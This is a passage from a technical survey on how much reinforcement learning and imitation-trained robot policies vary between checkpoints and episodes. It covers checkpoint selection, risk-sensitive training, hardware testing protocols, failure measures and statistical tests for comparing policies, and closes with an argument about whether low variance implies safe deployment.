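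This seems to contradict the 2021 comparison by Fujimoto and Gu, in which online TD3 barely varied over its last ten evaluations. But the 2021 runs stopped after one million steps, and longer training may have made TD3 less stable. The later study's measure is also stricter because it compares the worst of ten evaluations with a single earlier one, which may have been unusually high. Even so, a 30% chance of losing half the return suggests that online training does not reliably make late checkpoints steady.

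The 2023 paper introduced TD7, which adds four components to TD3. One of them chooses checkpoints during training, as follows:

1. Hold the policy fixed and run up to 20 episodes, keeping track of the lowest return.
2. Stop the test early if any return is below the lowest return of the saved checkpoint.
3. If the policy gets through all 20 episodes, save it as the new checkpoint.
4. Train for as many updates as there were steps in the test, then start again.

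The robot always runs the saved checkpoint. This method also trains on the test episodes, so it needs no extra steps in the environment. However, the policy stays unchanged while it collects data, which slows early learning. TD7 therefore uses only one test episode at a time for the first 750,000 steps. With this schedule, it averaged 5,379 on Walker2D after 300,000 steps, compared with 4,518 when it used up to 20 test episodes from the start and 2,897 when it used up to 50.

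Fujimoto and colleagues also compared the saved checkpoint with the current policy after a million steps of the same training procedure. The table shows mean returns over ten seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Saved checkpoint | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17,434 ± 155 | 17,420 ± 273 |
| Hopper | 3,512 ± 315 | 2,940 ± 636 |
| Walker2D | 6,097 ± 570 | 5,765 ± 800 |
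| Ant | 8,509 ± 422 | 8,748 ± 397 |
| Humanoid | 7,429 ± 153 | 7,162 ± 274 |

The checkpoint had the narrower interval on every robot except Ant, so it appears to reduce the differences between runs as well. But adding the same checkpoints to plain TD3 lowered its Walker2D return at one million steps from 3,946 to 3,266. It's unclear why, and some of the loss could be due to chance.

Ranking policies by their minimum return should favour steady ones. In 20 episodes, policy A has an 88% chance of failing at least once. If it does, its minimum is 50, compared with about 93 for B. But the published comparison of the minimum and the mean uses average returns, and neither gives clearly better ones. After five million steps on Walker2D, TD7 scored 7,397 with the minimum and 7,347 with the mean of 20 episodes. To find out whether the minimum selects steadier policies, someone would have to run the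 chosen checkpoints for several hundred more episodes and compare the spread of their returns.

A few test episodes can easily miss rare failures. A policy that fails 10% of the time, like the walker in the background section, has a 73% chance of passing three episodes. With 20 episodes, the chance drops to 12%, but training tests many policies. If ten policies in a row each fail 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that at least one completes its 20 episodes without a failure. TD7 doesn't retest a saved checkpoint, so a policy that passed by luck stays saved until another one beats its minimum. Its failure rate, like its mean, has to be measured on new episodes.

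### When the robot can't try the candidates

When TD7 trains offline, it doesn't use checkpoints, because it has no way to test them. A developer who tries 20 offline-trained checkpoints on a real robot exposes it to the falls that offline training was meant to avoid.

A compromise may be possible in practice. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose stating an online evaluation budget, the number of policies a developer can try in the real environment. They reanalysed published results to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given budget when picking at random from policies trained with different hyperparameters. The table shows their estimates for Hopper.

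| Policies tried | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 |

CQL's best result was 2,832 and behaviour cloning's was 2,179, but the original researchers had tried 30 settings for CQL and three for behaviour cloning. A paper that reported only the best results would show CQL far ahead. Someone who can try up to four policies would do slightly better with behaviour cloning, and someone who can try only one should expect about 1,800 from either algorithm.

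Kurenkov and Kolesnikov apply the budget to hyperparameters, but it makes sense to count checkpoints the same way, so testing the last ten checkpoints of one run uses a budget of ten. The budget doesn't include the number of episodes each policy needs. At 100 episodes per policy, a budget of eight means 800 episodes on the robot.

A developer who can't run any test episodes can try to predict a policy's return from recorded data. This is called off-policy evaluation. In *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024) used it to decide when a new policy is ready to replace an existing controller. They set aside some recorded episodes, drew up to 2,000 bootstrap resamples from them, and estimated the new policy's mean return from each resample. The 5th percentile of these estimates is an approximate 95% lower bound on the mean return. The new policy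 passes if this bound is higher than the existing controller's average return.

They compared three ways to make the estimate. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded episodes whose actions the new policy would be more likely to take. The weights multiply from step to step, so when episodes are long, a handful of them can determine the whole estimate. For example, if the new policy is 5% more likely to take each recorded action, an episode of 200 steps gets a weight of about 17,000. The model-based method learns a simulation of the environment from the data and runs the new policy in it. The doubly robust method combines importance weights with a learned value function.

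On two simple control tasks, importance sampling never detected when a new policy was better than the old controller, but the other two methods did. They needed a lot of data, with 280 of every 300 recorded episodes going to testing on one task and 400 of every 500 on the other. Each new check also used new test episodes, because reusing the same ones would bring back selection bias.

The results were less clear on hospital records of sepsis treatment. Only the doubly robust bound put the new policy above the recorded treatment, and nobody could run the policy on patients to see which estimate was right. There were also too few records for new test data at each check. A two-legged robot with hard foot contacts would probably be at least as difficult to model. Even a correct bound would apply only to the mean return, so a robot could still fall in one episode out of ten with a policy that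 passed.

A developer who works strictly offline is therefore better off deciding how to choose a checkpoint before training starts. The last checkpoint is a reasonable choice, especially if the learning rate falls to zero or the weights are averaged, because both make the exact stopping point matter less.

### Training for the worst episodes

Training can also target the variation between episodes directly, for example by maximising the mean return of the worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) instead of the mean return of all episodes.

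The usual method runs a batch of episodes, discards all but the worst tenth, and adjusts the policy to improve those. In a batch of 100 episodes, only ten affect the policy. *Return Capping* (2025) offers a way to use all of them. For a fixed threshold $\eta$, maximising the CVaR formula from the section on measures is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(R, \eta)\right],$$

where $R$ is the return of an episode. Training can therefore keep every episode and count any return above $\eta$ as equal to $\eta$. The paper proves that this is equivalent to maximising CVaR if the cap is set correctly.

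Making episodes steadier often lowers the average return. Suppose a fast gait returns 5,200 in 95% of episodes and 450 in the rest, when the robot falls, while a slow gait always returns 4,500. The fast gait has a higher mean, about 4,960. But its worst 10% of episodes average 2,825, so training for CVaR would favor the slow gait, which lowers the mean by about 9%. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows the same trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent trained for CVaR avoids a risky cell that has a higher average return.

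CVaR can also miss real progress. If a walker falls in 20% of its episodes, the worst 10% are all falls. Reducing the failure rate from 20% to 11% leaves the CVaR unchanged, provided that the falls are all equally bad. Researchers call this problem blindness to success. One solution is to maximise a mixture,

$$\omega\,\mathbb{E}[R] + (1-\omega)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R),$$

with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1.

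*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) presents a method that can train for this mixture or for CVaR alone, online or offline. Its critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Earlier offline methods, such as ORAAC (based on BCQ) and CODAC (based on CQL), also predicted the whole distribution, but they applied the risk measure at every step. This can make the policy much more cautious than the label "worst 10%" suggests, because assuming the worst 10% of outcomes at two independent steps means planning for something with a 1% chance, and at three steps for something with a 0.1% chance.

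Moghimi and Ku apply the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. On a simulated trading task, a version of their algorithm that differed only in applying the measure step by step was more conservative and had a lower average return. Their offline version, built on TD3+BC, matched CODAC on the worst 20% of outcomes when both learned from a trained agent's records, and beat both older methods when the records came from random trading.

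Training on whole-episode CVaR makes returns steadier, but it may make a robot's movements harder for an observer to predict. The policy needs to know how much reward it has already collected, because a robot close to the threshold $\eta$ gains nothing by going faster and loses a lot by falling. Two robots in the same posture may therefore act differently because one had a better start.

Distribution shift also limits this approach when training is offline. The critic may not predict a fall from a posture missing from the data, in which case training for the worst predicted outcomes won't prevent it.

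### A risk-averse offline method from 2026

Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, address datasets in which the same action sometimes leads to success and sometimes to failure. Their policy proposes several actions, and a critic predicts a distribution of returns for each one. They then choose the action with the highest value of

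$$\mathcal{E}(Z) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,(1-C_i)^{\delta}\, z_i}{\sum_i p_i\,(1-C_i)^{\delta}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the return $z_i$ and $C_i$ is the probability of a return no higher than $z_i$. Low returns have a small $C_i$ and therefore keep most of their weight. The exponent $\delta$, which has nothing to do with degradation, was 2 in nearly all their experiments.

With $\delta = 2$ and many closely spaced returns, this value is approximately the expected lowest of three independent returns, which is 86.5 for policy A and 94.1 for policy B. The rule therefore ranks B higher, as a comparison of worst episodes usually would. Unlike CVaR, the rule gives some weight to the better outcomes.

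Kang and Kwon swapped different rules into the same algorithm and measured the success rate of simulated robots in three mazes.

| Task | Mean | CVaR | Mean minus a variance penalty | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a large maze | 77% | 83% | 80% | 87% |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 38% | 54% | 46% | 71% |
| Ant in a large maze, exploratory data | 84% | 2% | 85% | 93% |

CVaR improved on the mean in the first two tasks but failed almost completely in the third, even though Kang and Kwon tuned its tail fraction for each task. A plausible reason is blindness to success. If most recorded attempts fail, the worst outcomes look the same for every action, so the critic can't tell good actions from bad ones.

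Kang and Kwon also report that the new rule reduced the variance of the critic's predicted returns on training data by 7% to 38%, but this doesn't measure how much real episodes vary. The success rates are more useful evidence. In the third task, failures fell from 16% to 7% of attempts. Training on the humanoid maze took longer, at 0.54 hours compared with 0.32 for a simpler algorithm with the same kind of policy.

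### Penalising heavy tails

The last remedy aims at the variation between neighbouring checkpoints. Jabs and colleagues gave PPO a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, and penalised states where this distribution had a high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. PPO makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive, which means that the action did better than expected. They subtracted the penalty from the advantage:

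$$\hat A_t \leftarrow \hat A_t - w\,\text{Kurt}\bigl(Z(s_t)\bigr),$$

where $Z(s_t)$ is the predicted distribution of returns from state $s_t$, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version penalised skewness, which measures asymmetry.

They trained each version with ten seeds and measured how much the return varied after one more update, as in the experiment in the background section. The table shows the standard deviation.

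| Robot | PPO | Critic predicts a distribution, no penalty | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 799 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |
| Hopper | 234 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Ant | 106 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 313 | 413 | 288 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Walker2D and Hopper, with similar average returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. The new critic alone made Walker2D less steady, so the benefit there came from the penalty.

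Jabs and colleagues think that the penalty helps where the critic poorly tracks the effects of updates. To test this, they measured the correlation between the variability of the critic's values and that of the actual returns. It was 0.20 on Walker2D, about 0.5 on Hopper and Ant, and 0.74 on HalfCheetah. The pattern fits their explanation, but four robots are too few to rule out others. For example, HalfCheetah is the only one whose episodes can't end in a fall, so it may have fewer disastrous outcomes for the penalty to remove.

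It is also not obvious why this penalty works. As written, it depends on the state but not the action, so it lowers the advantage of every action in that state by the same amount. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, such a term doesn't change the average update. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, which could let the penalty have an effect, but perhaps not the intended one of steering the robot away from risky states. A developer who wants to use the penalty should measure the spread after updates on their own robot, with and without it.

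## Measuring variation on a physical robot

A physical robot can't restart two policies from exactly the same state, as a simulator can. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of learning on physical robots, cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and then, after an unrelated change to the laboratory, in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions. If the true success rate had stayed the same, the probability of a drop this large would be about 0.2%. Someone who had tested one policy before the change and another after it would have blamed the second policy for the drop.

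### What hardware adds

The table lists sources of variation that most simulators leave out or hold constant.

| Source | Effect on an episode | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Loose joints and smooth grippers respond differently to the same command | Hours of use, and parts replaced |
| Battery | Low charge can reduce the motors' speed and torque | Charge before and after each episode |
| Lighting | Camera images look different from those in training | Light level at the camera |
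| Calibration | Sensed positions are off by a constant amount | Date and result of the last check |
| Delay | The policy acts on old sensor readings | Time from sensor reading to motor command |

Small sensor errors and delays can matter. If the shoulder sensor of an arm with a 40-centimetre reach is off by one degree, the gripper ends up 7 millimetres from where it should be, enough to miss a small object. A delay of 20 milliseconds would make a Walker2D policy act on a state two or three steps old.

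Some of these sources of variation also drift in one direction. A battery runs down and motors warm up during a session, so the policy tested last runs under the worst conditions.

### A protocol for comparing policies

1. Before testing, write down the starting positions, the time limit, the definition of success, and either the number of attempts or the rule for stopping.
2. Photograph each starting layout and restore it from the photograph before every attempt.
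3. Run every policy from one layout, in random order, before moving on to the next. Don't tell the operator which policy is running.
4. Repeat the whole set on several days.
5. Log every human intervention, with its time and reason.
6. Record joint positions, commands and video, and check the operator's scores against them.

The third step protects the comparison from drift. Suppose each day's conditions shift every policy's success rate by an amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If policy A runs on Monday and policy B on Tuesday, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of at least 14 points, however many attempts each policy gets. If both run on both days, a shift that affects them equally cancels out. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) used this design for a pair of robot arms, so that changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention would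 affect all policies about equally.

The day-to-day shift doesn't cancel out in an estimate of a single policy's success rate. With five days of testing, it contributes 4.5 percentage points to the standard error, so adding days reduces the error more than testing for longer each day.

*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) tested five policies on 28 combinations of instruction and layout, with three attempts each, for a total of 420. The operator saw only an anonymous label for each policy. The study dropped five more layouts before scoring because the operator couldn't reproduce them reliably. It then compared each pair of policies with a sign test, which uses the same calculation as the exact McNemar test but counts layouts instead of single attempts. Two of the five policies ran later than the others on all but three layouts, so drift could have affected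 comparisons involving them.

The log needs a clear definition of an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026) runs a robot continuously, typically for an hour, and counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or the operator stops it. An attempt still counts as a failure if the operator stops the arm just before it hits the table, because discarding the attempt would make the most dangerous policy look better.

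### Four imitation-trained policies on a low-cost arm

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the October 2026 study discussed earlier, followed parts of this protocol. A robot arm costing a few hundred dollars had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Two of the four policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned the task from scratch. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and had already been trained on other robot data. One operator ran 1,340 episodes over 17 days, mostly in blocks of ten fixed ball placements.

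The four SmolVLA seeds trained on 200 demonstrations succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 episodes. Most of this difference came from episodes in which the arm never started moving, which happened 8, 7, 4 and 0 times respectively. When the arm did start, the seeds had similar success rates.

A likely cause of the freezing is that the human operator took a median of 2.8 seconds to start moving in the demonstrations. SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy predict about 1.6 seconds of actions at a time, so at the start of most demonstrations the correct prediction was to stay still. Removing the idle period reduced Diffusion Policy's failures to start from 106 of 110 episodes to 15 of 150. This doesn't fully explain the freezing, because π0.5 also predicts about 1.6 seconds at a time and never froze.

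When trained on 100 demonstrations, one Diffusion Policy seed reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes and another in 2 of 20. Both usually missed on the first grasp, but the first seed was much better at recovering. Average first-attempt accuracy would not have shown this difference.

When a policy was tested twice from the same placements, its two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10 across 12 repeat tests. The outcome changed on 40 of the 120 placements. If placement had no effect and each attempt succeeded at random at the policy's average rate, 44 would be expected to change. A single success from a placement is therefore weak evidence that the policy can handle it.

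The study also shows why policies being compared should run in the same session. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 episodes and π0.5 in 30, but π0.5 ran on later days in dimmer light. In a separate test, brighter light raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 2 to 8 in 50 episodes, while SmolVLA's fell from 15 to 10, though that drop could be due to chance.

The operator knew which policy was running and scored each episode by hand. A later check against the recordings changed 27 scores (2%) and reduced successes from 473 to 463. A 2% error rate hardly matters when policies fail half the time, but it would make a 1% failure rate impossible to measure.

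All four policies learned by imitation, without any reward. Noise in repeat tests, lighting and scoring errors would also affect tests of a reinforcement learning policy, but the differences between seeds may not be the same size. Freezing could affect an offline algorithm such as TD3+BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions. An online policy rewarded only for delivering the ball would be less likely to freeze, though Walker2D does reward standing still.

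Each additional training seed on a physical robot takes more robot time and causes more wear. *Mulligan* used five training seeds in simulation but only one training run for each policy it plotted on the real robot. Its hardware error bars therefore show variation between test episodes but not between training runs.

### Failures with the same score

In the low-cost arm study, 877 of the 1,340 episodes failed. The arm never started in 282 of them, closed its gripper without the ball in 259 and lost its grip in 161. Another 127 were collisions, in which the arm knocked the ball out of play (79) or hit the basket, table or camera (48). A missed grasp and a blow to the camera both count simply as failures, but with a heavier arm working beside a person, those 48 collisions would matter far more than all the missed grasps. Successful episodes may also have included collisions, since the operator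 labelled only the failures.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends describing the failures and reporting other measures alongside the success rate. One such measure is how far each episode got. For the low-cost arm, the next table gives the percentage of episodes that reached each stage, with all amounts of training data combined.

| Policy (number of episodes) | Arm started moving | Gripper reached ball | Gripper carried ball | Ball in basket |
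|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (300) | 100% | 69% | 52% | 50% |
| π0.5, main version (200) | 100% | 89% | 68% | 65% |
| SmolVLA (200) | 53% | 38% | 29% | 28% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle period removed (150) | 90% | 53% | 37% | 33% |

SmolVLA delivered the ball in 28% of all episodes but in 53% of those in which it started, so its developer should look at the start of the demonstrations first. For π0.5, the largest loss came between reaching the ball and carrying it, so better grasping would help more.

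### Measuring the motion itself

Two successful episodes can also differ in ways that matter to someone standing nearby. Researchers can measure these differences from the robot's recordings, often without running extra test episodes.

**Trajectory spread.** The evaluator runs one policy $N$ times from the same starting position and compares where the gripper is at each moment. If $x_i(t)$ is its position in run $i$ and $\bar x(t)$ is the average over runs, the spread is

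$$S(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i(t)-\bar x(t)\rVert^2}.$$

A spread that grows from 2 millimetres at the start to 40 millimetres later suggests that the policy amplifies small differences, as happened with the simulated walkers. Differences in starting delay can distort this measure. SmolVLA took a median of 3.6 seconds to start moving, and one start in ten came after 16 seconds, so two runs along the same path could look far apart. It's best to align the runs at the first movement and report the starting delay separately. The evaluator should also plot the paths, because an arm that passes an obstacle on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half has an average path through the obstacle.

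**Peak speed.** The kinetic energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so even a brief movement at twice the usual speed has four times the usual energy. The highest recorded speed tends to rise as episodes are added, just as the lowest return in an evaluation tends to fall. Comparisons of peak speed should therefore use the same number of episodes, of similar length, for each policy.

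**Jerk** is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high values mean abrupt motion. Calculating it from recorded positions requires taking differences three times in a row, which greatly amplifies sensor noise. If each reading has a random error of 0.1 degrees and the robot records 30 readings per second, noise alone gives a typical jerk of about 12,000 degrees per second cubed. A smooth 90-degree movement lasting one second can have a peak jerk of 5,400. The evaluator therefore has to filter the recordings before calculating jerk, using the same filter for every policy.

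**Contact force.** A force sensor at the wrist can distinguish a light touch from a hard impact only if it samples fast enough. A recording with 30 samples per second has a 30% chance of capturing a 10-millisecond impact. Safety standards, covered in the next section, help determine how much force is acceptable.

**Changes in action.** The simplest measure of smoothness is the average size of $a_t - a_{t-1}$, the change in the command from one step to the next. This average depends on the control rate, since spreading the same movement over twice as many steps halves each change.

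Policies that predict several actions at once tend to make their largest jumps where one group of actions ends and the next begins. On the low-cost arm, the typical jump for Diffusion Policy fell from 8.1 degrees with 12 demonstrations to 1.0 with 200, and for ACT from 4.6 to 2.3. A second version of π0.5, fine-tuned by changing a number of weights equal to only 0.07% of the model's total, had jumps of 4 to 5 degrees and succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes. The main version had jumps of about 2 degrees and succeeded in 130 of 200 episodes. A smooth policy can still fail, for example by driving the arm into a table. SmolVLA had the smallest typical jump of the four policies but a low success rate.

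Reinforcement learning can produce jerky control because rewards often don't penalise it. In Walker2D, a policy that switches all six torques between −1 and 1 at every step pays the same small penalty as one that holds them at 1. A developer can subtract a smoothness penalty from the reward,

$$w\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. With $w = 0.01$, switching all six torques would cost 0.24 points per step, while holding them steady would cost nothing. Too strong a penalty could slow the robot's response when it stumbles, so falls need measuring along with smoothness.

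Changes in a policy's actions can also warn of a failure while the robot is running. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which measures how much the policy's distribution of possible actions changes over time. This catches erratic behaviour but can miss a stalled arm, because its constant output looks consistent. A second model therefore uses camera images to check the robot's progress. Together they detected over 97% of previously unseen kinds of failure by diffusion policies, in simulation and on hardware. A buyer would also need the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that stopped every episode would detect every failure.

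### Getting enough episodes

Testing by hand is slow. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that one evaluation of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy, took more than 2,500 episodes and 100 hours of human work. The paper's automated system runs about 500 episodes in 24 hours with around three human interventions. One trained model judges from camera images whether each episode succeeded, and another controls the robot to reset the scene.

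At that rate, the 299 failure-free episodes needed to bound the failure rate below 1% would take about 14 hours. The system also restarts motors that fail after a collision and keeps the arm inside a safe area. An evaluator should log both kinds of intervention, because the final score may not show that the policy tried to leave the safe area. The evaluator should also check the success judge's decisions by hand, for the same reason they would check a human scorer's.

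Stopping early can save episodes, but only with the right test. If an evaluator checks for a difference at ten equally spaced points and stops when a standard 5% test finds one, two equally good policies will appear to differ about 19% of the time. A sequential test allows repeated checks without this problem. A simple version works like a bet:

1. Start with 1 point, and run the old and new policies from each starting position.
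2. If only the new policy succeeds, multiply the points by 1.5. If only the old one does, multiply them by 0.5. Otherwise, leave them unchanged.
3. Stop when the points reach 20, and conclude that the new policy is better.

If the new policy is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20. If the new policy succeeds 80% of the time and the old one 50%, the test takes roughly 35 pairs of attempts on average. The evaluator must still set a maximum number of attempts, after which the result is inconclusive.

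*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a more efficient test that uses more attempts when two policies are harder to tell apart and keeps the number close to the minimum possible. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores other than success or failure, such as partial progress, so that an attempt that nearly worked counts for more than one that never started.

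Ranking many policies takes more evidence than comparing two. Five policies form ten pairs, and the simplest way to keep the overall error rate at 5% is to test each pair at 0.5%. In the betting test, this raises the target from 20 points to 200, which takes 14 wins in a row instead of 8. *AnyRank* (2026) reduces the evidence needed by shifting the allowed error between comparisons as testing proceeds.

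Distributed evaluation samples the differences between laboratories instead of trying to remove them. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at several institutions choose their own tasks and scenes and compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. Combining many of these comparisons gives an overall ranking. The ranking is better evidence that a policy works in varied conditions than a test in one laboratory, but an owner can't learn from it how often the top policy fails.

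### A 96% success rate in a car factory

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoid robots used it to sort loose metal brackets into containers. Their success rate was 96%, according to *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026). This is an impressive result on a working production line, but the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration of the task or the pace of the line (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

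If the 96% success rate came from 24 successes in 25 independent attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 80% to 99.9%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from 95% to 97%. The meaning of the rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the 96% applies to each bracket and a kit contains ten, the robot would complete only about 66% of kits without an error, assuming errors are independent.

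Even a precise average is a poor guide to the worst hour. Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour over an eight-hour shift and fails 19 times, a success rate of 96%. If the failures are independent, the worst hour will typically have about five of them. But if low sunlight blinds the camera for an hour and all 19 failures happen then, the success rate in that hour is 68%. A worker who has to fix the robot's mistakes could easily keep up if the failures were spread across the shift, but might have to stop the line if they all came in one hour.

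One failure may also cause another, for example when a dropped bracket blocks the next one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, therefore recommends treating a whole run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence between its jobs. If outcomes within the same hour have a correlation of only 0.05, 480 attempts estimate the average about as precisely as 120 independent ones.

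To judge the worst hour or shift, an owner would need the success rate for every hour, the longest run of failures and the intervention log. A bad shift could be defined as one with more than ten failures in any hour. The bound for single episodes also applies to shifts, so 59 independent shifts with no bad ones would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of shifts are bad.

The 96% success rate also can't be assumed to hold for other jobs. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that in laboratory tests, the same model succeeded in 93% of attempts to close a toolbox, 75% of attempts to take down a hanging cup and 52% of attempts to sweep rubbish into a dustpan. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the company that makes the Apollo 2, said performance dropped only slightly on the real production line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). Separate figures for each plant and day would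 show how large that drop was.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of episodes overnight, including under conditions that would damage a real robot. Researchers can also vary one factor at a time, such as friction or delay, to find out which ones cause falls. Simulated results only help if the simulator behaves enough like the hardware, and Zhou and colleagues found that differences between the two can affect some policies more than others. A simulator can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order even if its average success rate is about right.

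The usual way to check a simulator against the real robot is to run several policies, good and bad, on both and compare their scores and ranking. Comparing the types of failure is also useful, because the simulator is a poor guide if the arm drops the ball in simulation but never starts on the real robot. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* proposes this check for its 86 trained policies, comparing both success rates and the stage at which each episode fails.

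Simulated episodes can also make a hardware estimate more precise, which is the aim of *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). A standard way to combine the two is to take the success rate from many simulated episodes and correct it using a smaller set of starting positions tested in both:

$$\hat\mu = \text{mean}(\text{all simulated}) + \text{mean}(\text{real} - \text{simulated}).$$

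Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated episodes. From 50 other starting positions, it succeeds 40 times in the simulator and 32 times on the robot. The correction is −16 points, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 64%, the same as the estimate from the robot alone.

The gain in precision depends on how often the simulator and the robot produce the same outcome from the same starting position. If the outcomes differ for 10 of the 50 positions, the standard error falls from 6.8 points to 6.0, about the same reduction as 13 extra attempts on the robot would give. If they differ for 20, it rises to 8.7, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator or give it less weight. The evaluator can't tell which case applies from the two averages alone, 80% and 64%.

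## Judging whether a policy is predictable enough to deploy

Fujimoto and Gu thought that the variation they measured called into question whether offline reinforcement learning works for safety-critical uses. It is tempting to turn this doubt around and conclude that a policy with low variance is a safe one. That argument would rest on three premises:

1. A developer may get to judge an offline-trained policy only once before a robot starts using it. Fujimoto and Gu treat this as part of the definition of offline learning.
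2. Physical harm happens in single episodes, so a good average doesn't cancel it. Fujimoto and Gu make this point about poor episodes in general, and Flageat and colleagues make it with their breakfast robot, which burns the eggs about once a week.
3. People near a robot, and the engineers who protect them, rely on expectations of what it will do. Jabs and colleagues warn that policies with equal returns can behave very differently, which makes them hard to use in the real world.

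All three are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Strict offline learning allows only a single evaluation, but a robot's owner can usually run some trial episodes behind a fence. The robot then runs the same policy thousands of times. At 200 episodes a day, a 1% failure rate means about two failures a day. Variation between checkpoints and training runs affects a bystander only when someone replaces the policy.

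The premise about harm is the strongest of the three. Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 points for hitting somebody. A careful policy never hits anyone and earns 10 points per delivery. A faster one earns 12 per delivery but hits somebody in 1% of them, so it averages 11, and a developer who looks only at the average will install it. This is a good reason to limit the number of harmful episodes, but a weaker reason to limit variance, which also rises when some episodes go unusually well.

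### Steady policies that are useless or dangerous

A robot that never moves has almost no variance, so a walker that only stood still would have a worst-episode deviation close to 0%.

A policy can also fail consistently. An arm that traps a worker's hand against the bench in every episode varies as little as one that never does. Consistent failures are easier to catch, because the first test episode reveals the problem and somebody can fix the policy or put up a guard. An arm that traps a hand once in 500 episodes on average has an 82% chance of completing 100 test episodes without doing so. Low variance therefore makes a short test more informative, but only about the conditions tested. For example, online TD3 on the one-legged Hopper was almost perfectly repeatable until Ayabe and colleagues gave the Hopper slightly faulty joints.

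A policy can earn steady returns while moving differently each time, like the kitchen robot in the earlier example that takes a new route every morning. Jabs and colleagues point out that small changes in a policy's parameters can also make a robot's gait unstable, so two checkpoints with the same score may not be equally safe to stand near.

The reward may also leave out the harm. Walker2D's reward has no term for hitting a person, since the simulation contains no people. Suppose that ten handovers all earn a return of 95, but the arm presses on the worker's hand with 5 newtons in nine of them and 180 newtons in the tenth. Every measure of spread in the returns is zero, so an evaluator who cares about contact force has to measure it directly.

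### A limit on bad outcomes

The version of the argument that survives these examples asks for a limit on how often something bad happens:

$$P(H > h) \le p.$$

Here $H$ is the harm measured in one episode, such as the peak contact force, $h$ is the largest acceptable value, and $p$ is the tolerable rate. The claim applies to stated working conditions, and test episodes support it at a stated level of confidence.

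Low spread is partial evidence for such a limit. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, says how much it contributes when $h$ is above the mean:

$$P(H \ge h) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (h-\mu)^2}.$$

Suppose the peak force averages 30 newtons and the limit is 100. If the standard deviation is 5 newtons, at most about 0.5% of episodes can reach the limit. If it is 20, up to about 7.5% can. If the average is 98 newtons and the standard deviation is 5, up to about 86% can, because the policy is consistent but its average is too close to the limit.

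The inequality requires the true standard deviation, and it usually fails in practice because the evaluator has only an estimate. If an arm presses with 30 newtons in 99% of episodes and 200 in the rest, its standard deviation is about 17 newtons. But 50 test episodes have a 61% chance of including no 200-newton contact, in which case the estimated standard deviation would be zero. Counting clean episodes avoids this mistake, so low spread can support a failure count but shouldn't replace it.

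### Motion that a bystander can anticipate

A robot with a narrow distribution of outcomes can also move in ways that people don't anticipate. An arm that always makes the same strange detour, for example, will startle a visitor. Conversely, a mobile robot that steers around whoever is in its way takes a different path every time, but most people will find it easy to walk past.

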